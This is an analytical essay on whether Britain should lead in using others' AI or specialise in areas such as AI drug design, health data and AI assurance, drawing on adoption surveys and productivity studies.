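Testing, standards and diplomacy can give Britain influence, but they employ few people and add little to national income. Many writers on middle powers therefore think a country without frontier developers should become unusually good at using other people's AI. Others want it to specialise in something foreigners will pay for, such as AI for designing drugs. The sixth premise of the case against a frontier bid is that the alternatives are worth having, and it looks weak if neither plan would make Britain much richer.

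### The case for leading in use

*The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that middle powers can compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Unlike the poorest countries, middle powers have working companies and bureaucracies to transform. The Foundation for American Innovation's summary lists four problems they would have to solve: securing access to foreign models, reforming the public sector, finding a bottleneck in the AI economy to occupy, and supporting citizens as income moves from workers to shareholders and abroad to the countries that build AI. The last problem complicates the argument, because a country could adopt AI well and still lose income.

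The Tony Blair Institute recommends that Britain show the world how to apply AI in health, education, government, defence and science. It thinks AI could save the public sector £10 billion a year by the next general election and £34 billion a year by the one after. The larger sum is around 3% of current state spending.

Three guest writers for RUSI make a similar case for defence. They want Britain and Canada to fund military AI projects together, strictly favouring systems that forces can use over studies and workshops. The two countries would also buy equipment jointly and test it in shared war games. The writers think models close to the frontier are good enough for almost everything except some military tasks in which milliseconds matter. That exception could be a large one for defence, because an army using last year's model, unlike a hospital, may face an enemy with a newer one.

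All these writers assume that most of the gains from AI come from using it and that users can keep those gains. Their arguments also depend on foreign developers continuing to supply AI, which the American order of June 2026 made less certain.

### How much Britain uses AI

Surveys of AI use give very different answers. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 3,000 workers in each of seven countries in early 2026. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) put the same questions to nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. Britain's statistics office, the ONS, regularly surveys businesses. *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026) describes a government telephone survey of 3,503 businesses. *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham,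 2026) reports that the share using AI had doubled from 16% in a year.

| Measure | UK | US | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers using generative AI in their jobs, early 2026 | 36% | 43% | Italy 26%; average of six European countries, including the UK, 32% |
| Firms using any AI, according to executives, winter 2025–26 | 71% | 78% | Germany 65%, Australia 59% |
| Firms with at least 10 employees using any AI, ONS, June 2026 | 35% | – | – |
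| Businesses using AI, government telephone survey, early 2026 | 32% | – | – |

The executives' figures are probably too high. Bick and colleagues point out that large firms seem to be overrepresented, at least in the American sample, and that the researchers asked executives about their own use of AI just before asking about their firm's. But this bias matters less when comparing countries, and Britain is seven percentage points behind the US in both international surveys.

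Britain does better among small firms. Kelly (2026), in *UK small businesses are charging ahead on AI adoption*, reports research showing that small British firms had overtaken their American counterparts. This fits Bick and colleagues' finding that American workers are ahead only in workplaces with more than ten people. The Nordic countries may be ahead of Britain, since over 35% of firms in Denmark, Finland and Sweden already used some form of AI in early 2025.

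Most of this use is shallow. Only 10% of the AI-using firms in the ONS survey said they used AI extensively, which is about 3.5% of all firms with at least ten employees. Use also varies by industry, from 58% of firms in information and communication to 13% in construction. The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

Britain's mix of industries does not explain why it trails the US in using AI. Bick and colleagues calculate that Britain would use AI even less if it had America's mix of workers, occupations and firms. What managers do may be part of the reason. Across the six European countries, the mix of workers and firms statistically accounts for 55% of the average gap with the US, and adding differences in how much employers encourage staff to use AI accounts for nearly all of it. Workers also use AI more when their employer provides the tools, but training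 does not predict use. These are correlations, and firms may encourage AI most where it is already useful. Still, they give the government reason for caution about its promise of AI training for 10 million workers by 2030.

The evidence on public services is older and thinner. The National Audit Office, which checks government spending, reported in 2024 that 37% of the 87 public bodies it surveyed had deployed AI, usually for one or two purposes. American federal agencies listed more than 1,700 uses that year, but the list doesn't show how many staff rely on them. In a British trial in late 2024, 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's Copilot assistant and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own trial and found no robust evidence that the time saved was making staff more productive. Neither trial tested anything like the agents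 now on sale, but the department's finding still matters because the Tony Blair Institute's £34 billion figure depends on turning saved time into lower spending or more service.

### Has AI raised productivity?

Bick and colleagues asked users how much time AI had saved them in the previous week. Averaged over all workers, including those who never use AI, the savings were 2.3% of working time in the US and 1.0–1.8% in the European countries, so Britain is at least half a percentage point behind the US. If workers turned all their saved time into output, closing a gap of that size would be worth about £14 billion a year to Britain. That is more than the £11.7 billion it would cost to rent a gigawatt of computing, and it is the best argument for putting adoption first.

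Few companies report such gains yet. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 89% of executives said AI had made no difference to their firm's sales per employee over the past three years. The executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, while those in America expected 2.25%. The survey ended in January 2026, soon after good coding agents came into wide use, so it may already understate the effects.

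Industry statistics look more encouraging. Across 29 European countries, industries in which AI use was ten percentage points higher had two to five percentage points more productivity growth in the years up to 2024. Bick and colleagues found no such pattern for 2015–2019, before generative AI, which makes it less likely that these industries had always grown faster. They do not call the relationship causal, and its size is a reason to doubt that it is. If only the firms using AI gained, and they were of average size, each would have become 20–50% more productive. Gains that large are hard to reconcile with time savings of a few per cent. It is more likely that well-run industries were growing quickly for several reasons and also adopted AI early.

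Past technologies give some support to both optimists and sceptics. Output per hour rose by 85% in the US between 1995 and 2025 but by only 29% in the euro area, and economists have linked part of that difference to how American firms used computers. But in *Three theses on AI value capture*, Garicano and Saa-Requejo note that the US began spending $27 billion on digitising hospital records in 2009. More than a decade later, doctors spent about half their day on the records and a quarter with patients.

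### Where the profits go

Suppose a job takes £700 of staff time at a British accountancy firm. An AI tool that costs £50 halves the staff time, so the firm saves £300. If several AI developers compete for the firm's business, the price stays near £50, and competition between accountants passes much of the saving on to their customers. A foreign developer with no serious rival could charge almost £350, and nearly all of the saving would go abroad.

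Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect competition to win. A business can switch from one model to another much more easily than a person can leave a social network where their friends are. Open-weight models also limit what the leading AI companies can charge. In May 2026, a million tokens of output cost $1.15 from MiniMax's M2.5 and $25 from Claude Opus 4.6. The leaders must also keep spending their revenue on the next model. Garicano and Saa-Requejo compare them to EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s. EMI reinvested its scanner earnings to stay ahead of its rivals, and by 1980 it needed rescuing.

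But those prices also show that many customers will pay over 20 times as much for a better model. Garicano and Saa-Requejo are confident about users' gains only as long as developers keep competing, so they want middle powers to fund a shared open-weight model slightly behind the frontier. They also expect chipmakers and their suppliers to keep large profits, and few of those companies are British.

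Even if British customers get the savings, the Treasury may lose money. In the accountancy example, staff lose £350 of wages, and the Treasury loses perhaps £100 of income tax and National Insurance unless those staff find work that pays as well. The AI developer pays most of its tax abroad. Leicht argues in *The Awareness Gap* that the US can tax AI developers to help people who lose their jobs, but middle powers can't do so as easily. Britain could tax the spending of customers who have saved money or the extra profits of its own firms, but overseas investors own more than half of the shares in companies listed in London.

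The worst outcome would be for foreign firms to adopt AI while British ones do not. Yildirim (2026), writing about Europe, explains that countries benefit from cheaper imports when AI makes their trading partners more productive, but also face stronger competition from partners that adopt it faster. British accountants could lose the whole £1,000 to a firm in Dublin or Bangalore. Leicht told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice non-profit, that countries without frontier models would by default get the risks of AI and very little of the benefit. Britain would have fewer gains to keep if it failed to adopt AI, though adoption doesn't guarantee that it keeps them.

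### Comparative advantage and better models

A country has a comparative advantage in whatever it can make while giving up less of other things than its trading partners would. It can have one even if its partners are better at everything. Imagine that 100 specialists in each country can spend a year either improving AI models or designing drugs:

| Country | Model improvements, if all 100 do that | Drug designs, if all 100 do that | What one drug design costs |
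|---|---|---|---|
| US | 8 | 12 | 0.67 of a model improvement |
| UK | 1 | 6 | 0.17 of a model improvement |

The Americans are better at both improving models and designing drugs, but Britain gives up fewer model improvements for each drug it designs. If the British specialists divide their time equally, they produce half a model improvement and three drug designs. If they only design drugs, and trade three of the six designs for 0.4 of a model improvement each, Britain ends up with 1.2 improvements and still has three designs. The US gains as well, because it gives up 1.2 improvements for the three designs instead of the two it would have given up to produce them itself.

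If a new general model made American drug designers ten times as productive and Britain could not use it, an American design would cost only 0.07 of an improvement. Nobody would pay more for a British one, so three British designs would buy just 0.2 of an improvement, less than the half Britain could have made for itself. If British designers could use the model too, and also became ten times as productive, they would keep their advantage. So a better general model destroys a speciality if foreigners get much more out of the model, or if the product becomes so easy to make that nobody will pay much for it.

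Access to AI matters as much to a specialist as to any other user. Leicht thinks comparative advantage is enough protection only while AI remains mainly a civilian technology, because governments that come to see it as a weapon may stop sharing it.

### Isomorphic Labs and AI for science

Britain's best-known speciality is AI for biology. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold. Isomorphic Labs in London builds on that work to design drugs, and a public institute near Cambridge hosts the AlphaFold database. Few countries have so many experienced AI researchers and good biologists close together.

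*Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) describes how the state's Sovereign AI programme has invested in Isomorphic. But Alphabet founded the company in 2021, and the American investment firm Thrive Capital led a $600 million funding round in 2025. If the programme invested £10 million, the most it normally offers, it would own about 0.03% of the company at the $50 billion valuation Isomorphic was reportedly seeking, or 0.3% at a tenth of that valuation. Neither stake would give ministers much say over where Isomorphic does its research or who gets the profits. Britain would still get skilled jobs, and tax on any profits the company records there.

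A better general model could erode Isomorphic's lead in software fairly quickly, since academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within months. A successful drug would be harder to replace, because a competitor would have to make a new molecule, test it in the laboratory and then try it on patients for several years, and a patent can keep rivals from copying the original for 20 years. The lasting value is therefore in experimental results and patents, which belong to the company. A government that wanted more of that value could offer faster clinical trials in the NHS, Britain's public health service, in return for shares or cheaper drugs.

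### Health data

The NHS has treated nearly everyone in the country for decades and gives each patient in England a single number, so researchers can follow patients between hospitals. UK Biobank, a research charity, has genetic data and health records for 500,000 volunteers. Denmark also has excellent linked records, but for only about six million people. American companies hold data on far more patients, though people who change insurers or hospitals are often harder to follow.

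Better general models would probably make this data more valuable. Even a very capable model cannot learn what is in private medical records from the internet, but it can help researchers read millions of doctors' notes that once took people years to classify. A hospital can also change models and keep its data. The danger is that Britain gives the data away, because a company with a copy can keep training on it. It would be safer to let approved researchers bring their models to a secure NHS computer and take away only the results. The Tony Blair Institute argues that some health data is too sensitive to send abroad and will create little value unless Britain has the chips to process it.

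Public consent may be the hardest thing to secure when building specialised AI. A research team trained a model called Foresight to predict illnesses, using records from 57 million people in England with names removed. NHS England paused the project in 2025 after doctors' organisations complained that nobody had properly consulted them about using GP data that patients had shared for COVID-19 research. Britain had the data, researchers and computers for the project, and the objections that halted it were domestic.

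### AI assurance

Companies can pay an assurance firm to check the AI systems they buy or build. The firm might test whether a bank's lending model treats women unfairly, or whether a customer can trick an airline's chatbot into giving refunds. In 2024, DSIT counted 524 firms selling such services in the UK, with about 12,500 workers and a contribution of roughly £1 billion to the economy. Only 84 of the firms specialised in AI assurance. The industry was larger relative to the economy than its counterparts in the US, Germany and France, but it still employed only about one in 2,700 British workers.

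Britain's strengths in AI assurance are its large legal, accounting and insurance industries, and a supply of testers who have worked at AISI. Other countries can copy most of this, and the big accounting firms already have offices around the world. Cheaper AI will take over much of the routine work, such as running thousands of standard test questions. AI is less likely to replace a firm that signs its name to the results and pays compensation if they are wrong. Customers also have good reason not to rely on a developer's model to approve another copy of itself.

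Demand is the larger uncertainty, because few buyers pay for a check that nobody requires. The EU has postponed many of the rules that would create customers, while Illinois will require independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Insurers could create demand without a new law. In 1760, London's marine underwriters set up what became Lloyd's Register to inspect ships and learn which were fit to insure. Underwriters who cover a hospital or a bank against mistakes by its AI have the same reason to ask for an inspection first.
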